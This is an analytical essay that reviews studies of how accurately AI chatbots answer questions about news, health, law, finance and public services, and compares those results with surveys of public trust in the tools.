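The pope question comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at each broadcaster then rated the answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a slant that the cited article lacks).

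Some broadcasters added their own questions, which brought the total to just over 3,100 answers, but the main results cover only the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), presented the 45% figure as how often assistants misrepresent the news. TechRadar went further in *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?*, describing nearly half of the answers as "wrong, misleading, or just plain made up."

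But an answer could be true in every word and still belong to the 45%, for instance because it gave no source or linked to the wrong page. The figure closest to "wrong" is the 20% with significant accuracy problems. One product also did a lot to raise the total:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
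| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the 45% figure would be about 34%. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini's poor result came mainly from problems with its links.

The 20% includes answers that altered a quotation, and one bad detail in a long answer could be enough to count, so it isn't the share of answers that got the main point wrong. The journalists noticed small differences in wording, such as when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience" but the source suggested a lack of "preparation." Other mistakes could have misled someone about the law. Gemini answered that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law banned selling and supplying them.

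The rates also varied a lot by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The rate was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", but that question has no agreed answer, and a journalist who marks an answer down may be objecting to its balance rather than its facts.

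### Broadcasters grading answers about their own reporting

The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistants to use their own sources where possible. Germany's DW, for instance, wrote "Use DW sources where possible." Few ordinary users do this, and it gave the assistants another instruction they could get wrong. For example, when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked about the pope, ChatGPT supported part of its answer with a link to the Wikipedia page about Yle.

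The journalists graded answers that drew on their own outlets' work, so they knew the stories and could spot a misused article. But the broadcasters aren't neutral. They fear that AI answers keep people from visiting their sites, and the EBU used the results to press regulators for action. The answer about the pope was still wrong, but these interests give some reason to think that other graders would have found fewer significant issues.

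The versions tested are also more than a year old. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and their developers have replaced both several times. The study contains some evidence of progress since a similar BBC test six months earlier. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first test used paid versions of three assistants and the second used free ones. The share with accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance given that there were 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second.

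The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The following July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures, and no repeat seems to have appeared since. Newer evidence has to come from other tests with different questions.

### Newer models, higher and lower scores

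Researchers at Stanford asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about that day's news, in six regions and languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that many of the chatbots got more than 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers. According to PulseAugur's summary, *AI chatbots struggle with news accuracy, regional bias, and false premises*, they did worse when they had to answer in their own words, worse in Hindi, and particularly badly when a question assumed something false. People don't normally give a chatbot a list of answers that includes the correct one, so the 90% figure probably overstates how accurate the chatbots are in ordinary use.

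Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reported worse results in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four chatbots with 3,136 prompts. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. The rate was 26% for prompts on lasting subjects and 44% for breaking news. In one answer, Claude attributed quotes about campaigning to a US congressman who had died months earlier.

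A long answer will have difficulty avoiding "at least one factual error" because the small chances of error in each statement add up, as with the lists of diagnoses in the medical tests. A reader who wanted only one fact from the answer would face a much smaller risk of error.

Accuracy varied far more between chatbots in this test than in the EBU study. Forum AI's accuracy scores were 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. The differences between chatbots may have grown since 2025, and the EBU study didn't include Claude or Grok. Forum AI also graded answers differently, using its own software designed to predict how a bipartisan group of experts would judge each one. A flaw in that software could favor one chatbot's style over another's.

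Forum AI's most alarming finding, that 90% of answers about elections failed, has the same problem as the EBU's 45%. It counts any failure on accuracy, political bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### The same 22 questions for ten weeks

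The results of all these tests could depend on the day they were run. To address this, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff graded the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which covers matters such as balance on democratic questions).

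Chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations, much as chatbots in the finance tests gave British users American rules. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

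Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 70 answers per question from each chatbot, enough to find occasional errors that a single test would usually miss. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one day in ten would pass a one-day test 90% of the time. The design measures overall accuracy less well, because 22 questions cover very little of the news. One outdated fact about asylum support could lead a chatbot to give about 70 wrong answers.

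### Questions with a lie inside

Other researchers base their questions on false claims that are circulating. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat such claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots did so 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025.

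The rate roughly doubled partly because chatbots stopped declining to answer. According to NewsGuard figures quoted by the EBU, chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and 0% a year later. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covers January, eleven chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time. That audit used ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would add ten percentage points.

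Alongside its benchmark, Full Fact ran a trial in which its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were about to debunk. In the five months from February 2026, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, most of them about pictures and videos. For example, several models treated an AI-generated photograph of a damaged plane window as real. The failure rate can't be calculated without the number of questions asked.

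OpenAI objected that the reporters had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files, and had used a developer channel rather than ordinary ChatGPT. Google also objected to the channel and to the use of older models. It added that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. But by then Full Fact had published its articles online, and the trial had already shown that chatbots often correct themselves once they can find a fact-check.

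### Six chatbots against four search engines

None of those tests shows whether a person would have done better without AI. In July 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard to test this using 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR put them to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

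NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) counted a chatbot as debunking a false story if its answer challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately somewhere and ended with the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these failed completely, and anything in between was "muddled." A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

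In an NPR test, chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the stories in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%) (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). This is one of the most favorable results about AI and news, but NPR was also one of the 22 broadcasters in the EBU study, which produced one of the most critical.

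The chatbots' 7% failure rate is closer to NewsGuard's 28% than it looks, because it leaves out muddled answers, which must have made up about 18% of the total. If those count as failures, the rate rises to about 25%. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

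The standard for search was also lenient. A page with nine misleading links and one good one would pass, though a hurried reader might click on any of them. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was the Russian engine Yandex, and someone who uses only Google would need Google's own rate. All the questions came from just 15 stories, so the lead over search could shrink or grow if the test were repeated.

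The AI summaries that search engines put above their links did worse than the chatbots or the links. Google's summary appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. People who prefer search to chatbots may therefore be reading the least dependable AI answers in the test, depending on their search engine.

Google's spokesperson called the questions "rare" and said many of the failed responses still had useful links. Few people do ask questions such as why Ukraine bombed a monastery. But the test may have been easier than one using new false stories, because NewsGuard had already written fact-checks on all 15 stories. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which AI models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified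 fact-checker had addressed.

### What would count as doing well

The tests measure such different things that it helps to line up the failure rates with what each one counts:

| Test | Kind of question | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, elections only | Election news | A problem with accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| EBU | Audience questions | A significant problem on any of five criteria | 45% |
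| Forum AI, all subjects | News and consumer topics | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Current false claims | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR, strict reading | State propaganda | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| EBU, accuracy only | Audience questions | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| NPR, lenient reading | State propaganda | No challenge to the story at all | 7% |

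For everyday news questions, the EBU's 20% is probably the fairest starting point, although the models it tested are old and the graders were strict. The NewsGuard and NPR rates apply to a special kind of question. If one news question in fifty rested on a current falsehood, a 28% failure rate on those questions would add only about half a percentage point to a chatbot's overall error rate.

Whether sourcing should count towards accuracy depends on what the reader does with the answer. A bad link does little harm to someone who wants to know how many countries are hosting the World Cup. But someone reading about a disputed airstrike needs to see who reported it, so a false attribution is a real failure if they click the link.

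The choice of questions can also settle a comparison with search in advance. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes a test in which eight chatbots had to identify the source articles of 200 excerpts. The researchers deliberately picked excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. That made it fair to expect a correct answer, but it also meant that no chatbot could outperform Google. NPR chose stories that propagandists had spread widely online, which made search more likely to return pages repeating them.

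### What people believe afterward

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran randomized trials with 2,858 people to measure what they learned (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). In the first trial, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.

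Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the improvement was almost the same in each group. On the scale that Luettgau and colleagues used, doing research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Using AI instead of search widened it by 0.02 more, with a plausible range from -0.09 to 0.13. These results rule out the possibility that chatbots leave people much more misinformed than search does, but chatbots could still be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about half more effective. Chatbot users also finished sooner, in about 18 minutes rather than 20.

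In the second trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed some versions to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed, but these versions changed beliefs in true and false statements no differently from the ordinary one. This trial had no search group, so the comparison with search is based only on the 1,147 people in the first trial.

People can learn as much from chatbots as from search, even though a fifth of chatbot answers have serious accuracy problems. One likely reason is that many of the errors graders find, such as a misquoted minister, don't affect whether a broad statement about immigration is true. Another is that people who search also find false and outdated pages. The EBU study had no search group, so its 20% figure can't show whether its audiences would have been better informed without AI.

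The trial has limits. Most of the chatbots couldn't search the web, and all are now old. Some people in the comparison group may have seen AI summaries in their search results. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though the results were similar for all three companies' models.

The largest gap is in subject matter. Climate change and immigration are long-running issues that models have plenty of published material to learn from, while Forum AI found the most errors in breaking news. A trial on a story a few hours old would be harder for the chatbots, but people using search engines would also have only the early reports to go on.

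## Setting trust and accuracy side by side

Few researchers measure both public trust in chatbots and the quality of their answers. Which? did both in September 2025. Its researchers put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (mainly whether an answer came with suitable warnings). Which? also commissioned the polling company Yonder to survey 4,189 UK adults.

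The tools scored between 55% and 71%. In the survey, 51% of people said they use AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. In addition, 19% said they always or often rely on AI for medical advice, 17% for financial advice and 12% for legal advice. Which? concluded that there was a "worrying mismatch" between people's trust and the standard of the answers.

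### Is there a mismatch?

The six tools' average mark of about 66% can't be directly compared with the 47% of users who trusted them. A "reasonable extent" of trust, like "somewhat," isn't an error rate, and the marks cover much more than accuracy. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people trust AI too little. "Reasonable" trust in tools that earn two-thirds of the marks might be about right. Greenberg, in *UK Consumers Trust AI Search, But Should They?*, asks how reasonable that trust is, but the survey isn't enough to determine this.

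Comparing frequent users with users as a whole is more informative. Trust in AI is 18 percentage points higher among frequent users, though both groups choose from the same few products. Unless frequent users pick better tools, ask easier questions or mean something different by "reasonable," at least one group trusts AI too much or too little, but the survey doesn't show which group.

Which? also found that 34% of respondents believe AI draws on authoritative sources, but this was not always true. For example, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used a three-year-old Reddit thread to answer a question about when to book flights.

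ChatGPT, which almost half of AI users use, had the second-lowest score. The scores from the later test of money questions help show how far this result can be relied on.

| Tool | 2025: 40 questions on four subjects | 2026: 15 questions on money |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested |

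An average over 40 questions has a margin of error of about six points, by the same rough estimate used for the 15 money questions. ChatGPT was four points behind Copilot and seven behind Perplexity, which later fell from first place to joint last. ChatGPT was near the bottom both times, so its low rank is probably not just bad luck. Still, people may use ChatGPT because it is the best-known chatbot, without thinking it is more accurate than the others. A survey would have to ask about each product separately to show that their trust is misplaced.

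Even someone who knew every tool's overall score could have trusted the wrong one on a particular question. The researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance," although the yearly limit on these tax-free accounts was £20,000. According to Which?, ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score, corrected the mistake and suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

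The article gives little information on whether the tools did better in some subjects than in others. It compares only Google's two products by subject. AI Overviews did better on law and health, and Gemini on money and consumer rights. A full set of scores by subject would have had margins of error of around 12 points, because there were only about ten questions per subject.

The figures for reliance also don't show which subjects people trust AI with most. People may rely on AI more for medical advice than for legal advice because they have more medical questions. The figures depend on the wording of the question too. Which? cites research by Lloyds Bank in which 37% of AI users said they use it for investment research and recommendations, while 17% said they rely on it for financial advice.

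The 2025 study shows that many people trust tools that make potentially expensive mistakes, but not that this trust is greater than the tools' accuracy justifies.

### Four fields in one table

No other study includes both a poll and a test covering medicine, law, finance and news. The next best approach is to pair each field's most relevant trust figure with its most relevant accuracy figure.

| Field | Trust | Accuracy | Is it a fair pair? |
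|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 76% of Americans who get health information from chatbots call it at least somewhat accurate (Pew, October 2025) | 82% of answers about a wrist injury had no inaccurate or misleading statement (ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity, 2026) | Partly. Both concern factual information from chatbots, but the test covers one injury |
| Law | 69% of UK online volunteers trust chatbots at least somewhat (Enock and Margetts, December 2025) | The best of 23 models met 76% of experts' criteria on civil legal problems (Qwen 3.8 Max, six US states, 2026) | No. The opinions are British and the law is American |
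| Finance | At most 30% of Americans have at least some confidence in AI's expertise on managing money (Gallup and Edward Jones, spring 2026) | Five free tools earned 58% to 67% of the marks for accuracy (Which?, UK, 2026) | No. The countries differ, and expertise is more than correct information |
| News | 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, including 44% of those who use them for it (Reuters Institute, dozens of countries, 2026) | 80% of answers had no significant accuracy problem (free ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, 18 countries, 2025) | Mostly. Both are international and concern everyday use, but the dates differ |

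We can fairly compare a poll on trust with a test of accuracy only if both cover similar people, products and tasks. Even then, we can only tell whether people trust AI more in the fields where it performs better.

From highest to lowest, the order for trust is medicine, law, finance, news. For accuracy it is medicine, news, law, finance. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones:

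ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of fields and d is the difference between a field's two ranks. Medicine has the same rank in both orders, the ranks for law and finance each differ by one place, and those for news differ by two. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4, which suggests modest agreement.

That result depends heavily on which figures go into the table, and changing one defensible figure can reverse the conclusion. The trust figure for medicine comes from people who use chatbots for health, so we could reasonably use the 44% for news, which also comes from users. News then moves above finance for trust, and the correlation rises to 0.8. Alternatively, we could keep the public's 20% for news and change the accuracy figure for medicine to 44%, the share of people in the British trial who chose the right course of action with a chatbot's help. Medicine then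 drops from first to last for accuracy, and the correlation becomes −0.8.

Better figures for the same four fields wouldn't solve the problem. Four fields can be ranked in 24 ways, so even if trust had nothing to do with accuracy, the rankings by trust and by accuracy would be identical or exactly opposite 2 times in 24, or 8.3% of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5% before they treat a result as more than luck, so no rank correlation across four fields could meet the standard. With five fields, a perfect match would meet it, at 2 in 120, or 1.7%, but swapping two neighboring fields in one ranking would raise the probability to 8.3%.

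### One opinion of chatbots, or several?

The UK survey by Enock and Margetts avoids some of these problems because it used the same scale for every topic. It has no question about finance, and its closest topic to news is elections.

The gap between the most and least trusted of the survey's five factual topics is nearly eight points, only a little more than chance would produce. If people trusted chatbots equally on all five, a survey of this size would still show a gap of at least seven points about one time in twenty. Trust is probably a bit lower for elections, but the order of the other four topics could easily change in a new sample.

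Trust varies much more between people than between topics. On health, weekly chatbot users and everyone else are about 29 points apart, by the rough calculation from the survey's odds ratios. That gap is nearly four times the range between topics. How often someone uses a chatbot therefore predicts their trust better than the subject of the question does, as we would expect if people mostly have one general attitude to chatbots.

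People do distinguish between topics, though. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 5,151 people judged a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were skeptical of the medical answers whether or not the chatbot showed its sources or how confident it was. The experiment varied both the topic and whether the answer was correct, so worse medical answers probably don't explain the skepticism. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta at the time, suggest that the higher stakes do.

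It makes sense to be more careful when a mistake could injure you, but you can do that without knowing where chatbots make mistakes. A person could be wary of every medical answer and relaxed about every legal one with no idea which subject chatbots handle better.

### Public services: the highest trust and a long tail of bad answers

Public services aren't one of the four fields, but their trust and accuracy data are more comparable than those for law or finance. The UK volunteers trusted chatbots most on public services (70.8% at least somewhat), and the Open Data Institute, a London research organization, tested AI on the same subject in the same country at about the same time.

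*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 2,781 pages of the British government's website, gov.uk. A language model wrote about 22,000 questions and reference answers, using posts from online forums as a guide to how people phrase things. The researchers then tested 11 models, each on between 500 and 7,355 of the questions.

A program marks each answer by splitting it into separate claims and checking each claim against the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of claims that the reference supports, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference (up to a maximum of 1). If the reference contains ten facts and a model makes 12 claims, nine of them supported, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9, and its score is about 0.82.

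Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but these averages combine typical answers with much worse ones. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. Those figures, and the spread of its scores, are about what we would see if 85% of its answers scored around 0.95 and the rest scored close to zero. Some of the zeros could be marking errors, but a model that is nearly perfect most of the time and useless about one time in seven is harder to use safely than we would expect from its average.

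This is inconsistency from one question to the next, and the test doesn't show whether a model changes its answer when someone repeats a question. In one example from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In another, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland that isn't available there. The models almost never declined to answer, and the highest rate of declining in the main test was 1.4%.

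Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that answer quality varied most on specialized or less common questions. Its headline is harsher than the institute's own summary, which describes the models as generally accurate. Both descriptions fit the scores, depending on whether one considers the typical answer or the worst ones.

The scores may also be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku came first, but its answers made nearly 17 more claims on average than the reference answers, which are only about 500 characters long. To score 0.87 on a question, a model needs the reference to support at least 77% of its claims. Such short texts seem unlikely to support that many, unless the model repeated itself or the marker accepted claims the reference didn't support. The marker was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 tested. Majithia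 and colleagues checked a sample of 100 outputs by hand and found only minor disagreements. On the other hand, the models answered without searching the web, so products that look up gov.uk might do better.

Whether 70.8% is too much trust depends on how strongly people trust these models. Trusting them "somewhat" seems about right, since most of their answers are good and a minority are very bad. The 23.5% of people who trust chatbots "very much" on public services have more reason to worry, especially if they don't check the answer before filling in a form. People who don't trust chatbots at all may be missing out on answers that are usually correct.

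### Where over-trust and under-trust look largest

Over-trust looks largest among regular chatbot users who have a legal problem. The same rough calculation as for health suggests about 80% of weekly users in the UK sample trust chatbots at least somewhat on legal matters. But even the best models in Vals AI's tests fell short on more than half of the legal research questions and did poorly on recent immigration rules.

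Those tests are American, but British evidence points the same way. Which? found that AI tools commonly overlooked differences between the UK's regions, particularly on legal questions. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who does a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence, because people who trust a chatbot "somewhat" may still check its answer, and an answer that isn't fully correct can still help.

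In medicine, the danger is greatest for people who use a chatbot to decide whether they need a doctor. Going by the figures in the table, users' trust looks roughly right for factual questions. But some users have skipped a medical visit on AI's advice, and people in the British trial usually chose the wrong course of action. Users could over-trust AI as much here as in law, or more, but confidence in this is low because the trial used models that few people still use.

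Under-trust looks largest among people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 17% of them trust news from chatbots, although most answers in the broadcasters' test had no significant accuracy problem and chatbots did better than search engines in NPR's propaganda test. These people probably underrate chatbots, but they may not lose much by it. People in the UK government's trial learned about as much from search as from chatbots, and someone who reads a good newspaper has little need for either.

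In finance, people may trust AI too little for some tasks and too much for others. Few Americans have confidence in AI's financial expertise, but GPT-5.2's general advice on saving and investing would leave most people better off by the standards of economic theory, so people who ignore such advice may be trusting AI too little. Someone who asks a free chatbot for today's best savings rate and acts on the answer is probably trusting it too much. No survey has measured trust in AI for these two tasks separately, so this is little more than an informed guess.

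All of these verdicts depend on which product a person uses. Paid models did better than free ones in Saturn's finance test, and AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) points out that most people use the free versions. Polls about "AI chatbots" can't distinguish someone who trusts a weak free model too much from someone who trusts one of the strongest models too little, because both may give the same answer.

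### Better answers, cooler attitudes

Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, while AI models kept improving. These trends are not enough to conclude that trust is falling as it becomes more deserved, because both parts of that claim need qualification.

The evidence of improvement on everyday questions is mixed. All five tools that Which? tested in both years scored lower in 2026, by an average of five points, but the second test covered only money and used somewhat different criteria, so the lower scores don't show that the tools got worse. Tests that stayed closer to their original form had conflicting results. Scores improved in the BBC's news tests and on the early versions of Vals AI's finance test. But newer OpenAI models were no better on average than older ones at judging how urgently people need care, and chatbots repeated false news claims more often in 2025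 than in 2024.

Attitudes have cooled mostly towards AI's effect on society and the companies behind it. Hale reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) that three in five Britons weren't fans of the AI giants in October 2026. A single poll can't show a trend, and this one was about the companies, not their chatbots' answers. In Enock and Margetts's survey, 70% of people were worried about the risks of chatbots and 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits, so many must have been both.

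In Gallup's polls, Americans' opinion of AI's medical and financial advice, compared with advice from people, improved slightly between 2023 and 2026. So beliefs about how good AI is have probably moved in the same direction as its accuracy, but slowly.

If AI's accuracy rises faster than people's trust in it, over-trust will shrink and under-trust will grow, even if nobody changes their mind. Someone who stopped using a chatbot in 2023 after it gave them bad medical advice may have been right at the time but be too distrustful now.

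## Experiments on whether people can tell right answers from wrong

Pollsters ask people whether they trust chatbots with health questions, but don't show them any answers. In an experiment, researchers can show people accurate and inaccurate answers, already checked by experts, and compare how much they trust each kind. The difference measures how well people can tell right answers from wrong.

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people accepted good advice only 12 or 13 percentage points more often than bad advice. Most adults know something about used cars, but fewer can judge advice about a collapsed lung or a planning dispute.

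### Medical answers that doctors had checked

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 300 people. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the AI answers, and the team classed 56% of those answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. Each participant saw ten answers drawn at random from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

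One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed." That sounds suitably cautious, and a reader who doesn't know what causes the condition can't see the problem with it.

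In one experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them, imagining that they were the patient:

| | Doctor's answer | Accurate AI answer | Inaccurate AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

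People called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid, eight percentage points less than the accurate ones. At these rates, someone choosing between an accurate and an inaccurate answer by whether each seemed valid, and guessing at random if both or neither did, would pick the accurate one 54% of the time. The differences in people's willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance.

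The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors on the forum answer voluntarily and may not give their best or most thorough answers. Some of their replies are full of typos, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. A doctor in a clinic would also ask questions before answering.

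Laypeople may also have been right to accept some of the "inaccurate" answers. If one physician called an answer accurate and the other three chose "maybe," it went into the low-accuracy group. The physicians also knew they were grading an AI. Shekar and colleagues found that other physicians who didn't know the source rated AI and doctors' answers about equally, while those who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower.

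GPT-3 is also far behind current models. Newer models give fewer bad answers, but those answers could well be harder to spot because they are better written.

In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the kind of answer, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This doesn't show that they would miss mistakes, because someone who can't tell who wrote an answer might still notice that it recommends a dangerous dose. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people did better, identifying the source of health answers correctly about 65% of the time.

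### Preferring ChatGPT to a lawyer

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, studied legal advice in three experiments with 288 people in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an online forum. Both ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, and specialist lawyers answered all of them. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

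Fifty people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new people, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, at 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people who knew who had written each answer rated the two almost equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In the last experiment, 110 people tried to identify the source. Given one answer of each kind, they would have correctly told which was which about 59% of the time, slightly better than chance.

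These results show a slight preference for ChatGPT's answers. They don't show over-trust, because Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was accurate. Preferring ChatGPT's answers was a mistake only if they were worse.

Some of the answers do give reason for concern. One person wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission and can be any material or color, unless the property is listed or in a place such as a conservation area. If the lawyer is right, someone who acted on ChatGPT's answer might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

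In another case, a driver's ticket supposedly cited the "Road Traffic Offenses law." ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the section meant. The lawyer worked out that the ticket was probably for breaking section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. But two examples aren't enough to tell which source was better across all 18 questions. Law professors in the Stanford contract law study also usually preferred AI answers.

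The lawyers also worked under unusual conditions. They had to give advice in a short paragraph without meeting the client, and the researchers cut the lawyers' restatements of the facts. To test whether people can recognize bad legal advice, someone would need to repeat the experiment with answers that other lawyers had already graded.

### Investors and their advisers

In an older experiment, reported in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), people received advice from an AI while making uncertain decisions with real payoffs. They followed the advice too readily, even when it contradicted the information in front of them, and this cost both them and others money. Because money was at stake, the result is better evidence of reliance than a rating of how trustworthy some advice seems. The experiment didn't involve financial products, and it doesn't tell us how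 well people judge a current chatbot's advice about a pension or a share.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues asked 64 people to play investors with particular needs, such as a cautious one who wants steady dividends. An LLM interviewed them about their preferences and then discussed companies with them one at a time. Participants rated each company as an investment. A financial expert had already scored how many of the investor's three criteria each company met, so the researchers could check whether the conversations had led people to suitable choices.

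Participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. Some compared an extroverted adviser with a more conscientious one. They were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser and reported more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice. If this is generally true, customers could give higher satisfaction scores to products that give worse advice.

Still, the sample was small, and the researchers split it between two studies, one on personality and one on personalized advice. Participants were also acting out someone else's preferences. A person who really needed dividends to pay the rent might check more carefully whether a company pays them.

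### News summaries without the article

No published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary readers believe accurate AI news summaries more than inaccurate ones when they don't have the original articles.

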